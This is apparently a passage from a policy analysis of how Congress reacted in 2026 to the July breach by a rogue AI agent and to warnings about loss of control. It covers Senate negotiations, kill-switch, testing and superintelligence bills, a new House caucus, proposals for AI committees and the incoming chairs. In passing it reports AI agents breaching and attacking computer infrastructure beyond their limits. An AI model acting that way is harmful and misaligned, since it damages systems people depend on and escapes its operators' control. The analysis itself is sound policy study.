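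The main Senate negotiations involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee. They built on the Thune bill the committee had approved in 2024. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wasn't part of the talks and opposed a light-touch approach.

Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that they would let the industry police itself. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz said that any markup would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The negotiators and their critics agreed that there was a danger but disagreed about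 how strict the rules should be, which is also where bipartisan work on AI had broken down in the states.

Hawley and Blumenthal used the incidents more directly. In a letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the threat to computer infrastructure, and asked for a vote on their testing bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down.

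Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went furthest. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, according to Reason, would outlaw AI that surpasses humans, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), as a priority for the next Congress.

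On November 19, Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, announced the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In their press release, they cited the July breach and Anthropic's disclosures as reasons for forming it. They plan to bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief members quickly after an incident. This could shorten the delay between an accident and an informed response, but a caucus can't report a bill to the full House.

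Seven of its 26 founders were Republicans, a number Smalley called notable because the White House opposed regulation. But Republicans held about half the seats in the House. If members had joined without regard to party, a group of 26 would have seven or fewer Republicans only about one time in 70.

| Response | Main risk | Stage of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck Schumer's request for a classified briefing | Cyberattacks and China | Mentioned |
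| Sanders's private briefing | Loss of control | A session of its own, though not a committee's |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz talks | Advanced AI; text not released | Not yet a new bill |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Loss of control | Bill, since September 2025 |
| Lieu–Moran kill switch bill | Loss of control | Bill |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence | Bill, since September 2026 |
| House caucus | Misuse, loss of control, national security | Mentioned; the caucus plans to promote bills |

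Loss of control had reached the fourth stage before the breach and had gone no further by early December, although the number of bills and sponsors had grown.

Some of that growth would probably have come anyway. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), published as a draft on June 2, already had a first title on governing frontier AI. That month, the House Science Committee also took up a bill to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, in law. The committee's Republican chair said the center's funding should perhaps be higher than even the proposed amendments would allow (Babin, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). Birkland would expect an accident to help people who already have proposals ready, but their earlier work makes the accident's own effect hard to isolate.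 Repeating his count of testimony before and after July would help, though a midterm election in between would blur the result.

Five months is also a short time, since Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Solender observed that members of the two parties now cooperate most often during crises, and cited the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that passed after the Capitol attack and the pandemic. Only the gun law closely resembles Birkland's cases. It passed about a month after a school massacre in Uvalde, Texas. The semiconductor law was partly a response to the chip shortage during the pandemic, but the infrastructure law mostly dealt with problems that existed before the pandemic and the Capitol attack.

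### Hearing researchers without the companies

Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private, one-hour briefing on September 16. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. No AI company was due to speak. The Next Web contrasted this with the 2023 Insight Forums, where technology executives were prominent. It also suggested that a private meeting would reduce the pressure to perform for cameras, though the forums were closed to cameras too.

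The doomsday forum of December 2023 is a closer comparison. It gave 17 people about seven minutes each. Sanders's three speakers could have had 20 minutes each, and one of them could explain a real incident.

Leaving out the companies removed an obvious financial interest, but it also meant nobody from OpenAI would be there to answer questions. The company presumably knew things about its own agent that an outside investigator didn't. Tegmark isn't neutral either, since his institute campaigns on extreme risks. By Krehbiel's reasoning, senators learn more when usual opponents agree, which can't happen on a panel chosen from one side.

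The briefing also left no official record. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argued in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Schumer made a consequential mistake in 2023 by doing much of the Senate's work behind closed doors. They had told him so that June. Their argument applies equally to a closed meeting with critics of the industry. According to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), Schumer requested a classified briefing on September 14 so that officials could explain how they were testing models and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Secrecy is better justified there, because public answers might help an attacker.

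It is harder to tell whether an earlier event, in spring 2026, was a hearing. One expert told senators that a 10–20% chance of catastrophe was no exaggeration. Another, a scientist speaking remotely from Beijing, said that nobody had a proven way to make superintelligence safe. Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026) calls the event a hearing of the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions (HELP) committee. But this is a machine-written summary that gives the scientist in Beijing two different names, so it is weak evidence that the event was a hearing.

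The distinction matters because senators in the minority can't convene a formal hearing, but they can hold an event that looks like one. If the committee's Republican chair, Bill Cassidy, called this event, loss of control got a formal hearing months before the breach, without an accident to prompt it. If a Democrat organized it, it was closer to Sanders's briefing. The committee's official list of hearings would show which it was, and until someone checks, the event shouldn't count as a hearing.

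### A new committee or the old ones?

No existing committee clearly covers loss of control, and after the breach several Democrats proposed creating one that would. Keith (2026) reported on September 29 in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted a dedicated Senate panel to coordinate AI policy. Lieu had privately suggested a select committee to House Democratic leaders.

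By late November, Senate Democrats were debating how best to set guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Their options were a joint committee of both chambers, a select committee in the Senate, or existing committees.

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a bipartisan committee of both chambers with the power to write laws and oversee the industry, "just as we did with nuclear energy in the 1940s" (Slotkin (2026)). She proposed it in an interview on December 6, along with an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China (Popli (2026), *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). The liberal Center for American Progress also favors a joint panel because it considers the threat from AI that automates AI research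 too urgent to wait (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*).

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, supports Slotkin's point about speed, because it seldom needed a conference between the House and Senate. It is a poor model for safety, though, because Congress created a separate safety regulator only after the committee had lost its monopoly. An AI committee would have less control over information, since companies hold most of it and outside researchers can sometimes find the rest. But it could still become the only place where a member worried about AI can take a bill.

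Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a Senate select committee on AI in a November 19 letter to the two candidates for majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). It would work alongside the existing committees and keep a "constant spotlight on AI". He added that it would position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI, an argument unlikely to attract Republican members.

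Such a committee's powers would depend on the resolution that created it. Even if it couldn't report bills, it would have staff and public hearings, which the 2023 forums lacked, but it would have to pass its recommendations to the chairs of other committees. The Senate's Year 2000 committee did well, but it worked under a fixed deadline, which AI doesn't have.

Schumer's spokesperson told Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, that Schumer had spent months working with incoming committee chairs and members on an AI agenda so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. Existing committees can hold hearings and report bills at once, and nobody has to persuade their chairs to give up jurisdiction. But the senators' 2024 roadmap also relied on existing committees, and little came of it.

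Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who challenged Schumer for the leadership, wanted to create a joint committee and strengthen existing committees. He also proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory office that Congress closed in 1995. He was responding to Hickenlooper's letter, which had in effect invited the two candidates to compete for votes on AI. A similar rivalry between Muskie and Nixon had produced a strict air pollution law. This time the candidate with the more detailed public plan lost, though senators had many other reasons for their choice.

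### New chairs in January

Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and will take control on January 3, 2027, so new committee chairs will decide what gets a hearing. The majority party picks Senate chairs mainly by seniority, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. If it does so on Commerce, Cantwell, who was left out of the September talks, will succeed Cruz. At HELP, Sanders would be in line for the chair and could then call a formal hearing on superintelligence.

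Chairs will also gain the power to subpoena documents and witnesses, which matters for risks that companies know the most about. Most House chairs can issue a subpoena alone. In the Senate, the Commerce and Judiciary chairs generally need a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member, though committees can rewrite these rules in January. The first targets may not be AI developers, since a scandal with named executives is easier to investigate than a danger nobody knows how to measure. In late November, the five most recent entries in a list of planned investigations all concerned the chipmaker Nvidia, its chief executive's return and export controls (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Republicans led two of the five.

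Passing legislation will still require consensus. Democrats will have a 56-seat majority, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). Even if all 56 agree, they will need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. Van Hollen had wanted to change how the filibuster works (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*), so his defeat makes that change less likely.

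Schumer announced his timetable on December 7. In the first 100 days he plans bills on the minimum wage, health care, tariffs, the war with Iran and stock trading by members of Congress. AI regulation comes later in 2027, first on a list of subjects that need more negotiation (Rainey, 2026, *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda*). That is a high place for a subject that had no floor vote of its own in 2024. But attention to an accident usually fades, and the breach will be a year old by the middle of 2027. Schumer is betting that concern about AI will last or that another incident will renew it.

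### Which risks gained?

The breach mostly drew attention to dangers of the same kind. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote about agents attacking computer infrastructure, Schumer asked about cyberattacks, and the House caucus warned in a one-page summary that AI had made hacking much easier. The best-known new remedy, the kill switch, also suits the case of a runaway agent. It might not have helped with the German wiki, because a switch is useful only if someone knows something has gone wrong.

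The employees' warnings had a wider effect. They weren't about any particular kind of attack, and the proposals that followed them were about superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves. Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority, Van Hollen's plan includes one, and Hickenlooper asked the Senate to consider one. Biological weapons gained less attention. Hickenlooper listed them beside cyberattacks, but they had been in bipartisan documents since the roadmap. Catastrophic risk gained attention overall, though unevenly, and the people who resigned seem to have done more than the accident to broaden the subject.

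Diffuse harms didn't lose ground overall, but the election helped them more than the breach did. More than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, Hickok and Rotenberg reported. Because the question combined the two, the result includes both voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of extinction. Hickenlooper's letter mentioned young people who can't find a first job, rising energy bills and farmers short of water. Slotkin included data centers in the pause she proposed.

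The remedies were less balanced. Hickenlooper's suggestions for a "day-one plan" covered independent evaluation of models, cyber and biological risks, and corporate accountability. He offered nothing specific on jobs, electricity bills or water, although he had separately sponsored a bill to collect data on AI at work. Van Hollen did include electricity costs and worker protections. On jobs, a bipartisan bill that predates the breach would only create a commission to study AI's effects on the economy, with an interim report due within seven months, according to MeriTalk's *House Companion Proposal Aims to Launch Commission to Study AI US Jobs* (2026).

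Neither Hickenlooper's letter nor Giella's account of Van Hollen's plan mentions discrimination or the erosion of trust in what people see and read. Such harms can hardly have a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because they aren't sudden or concentrated in one place. A different kind of event can sometimes draw attention to them, as the Santa Barbara oil spill helped campaigners against car exhaust, but only if people see the event as a sign of a larger problem. So far, members of Congress have mostly treated the July breach as a sign of more breaches to come.
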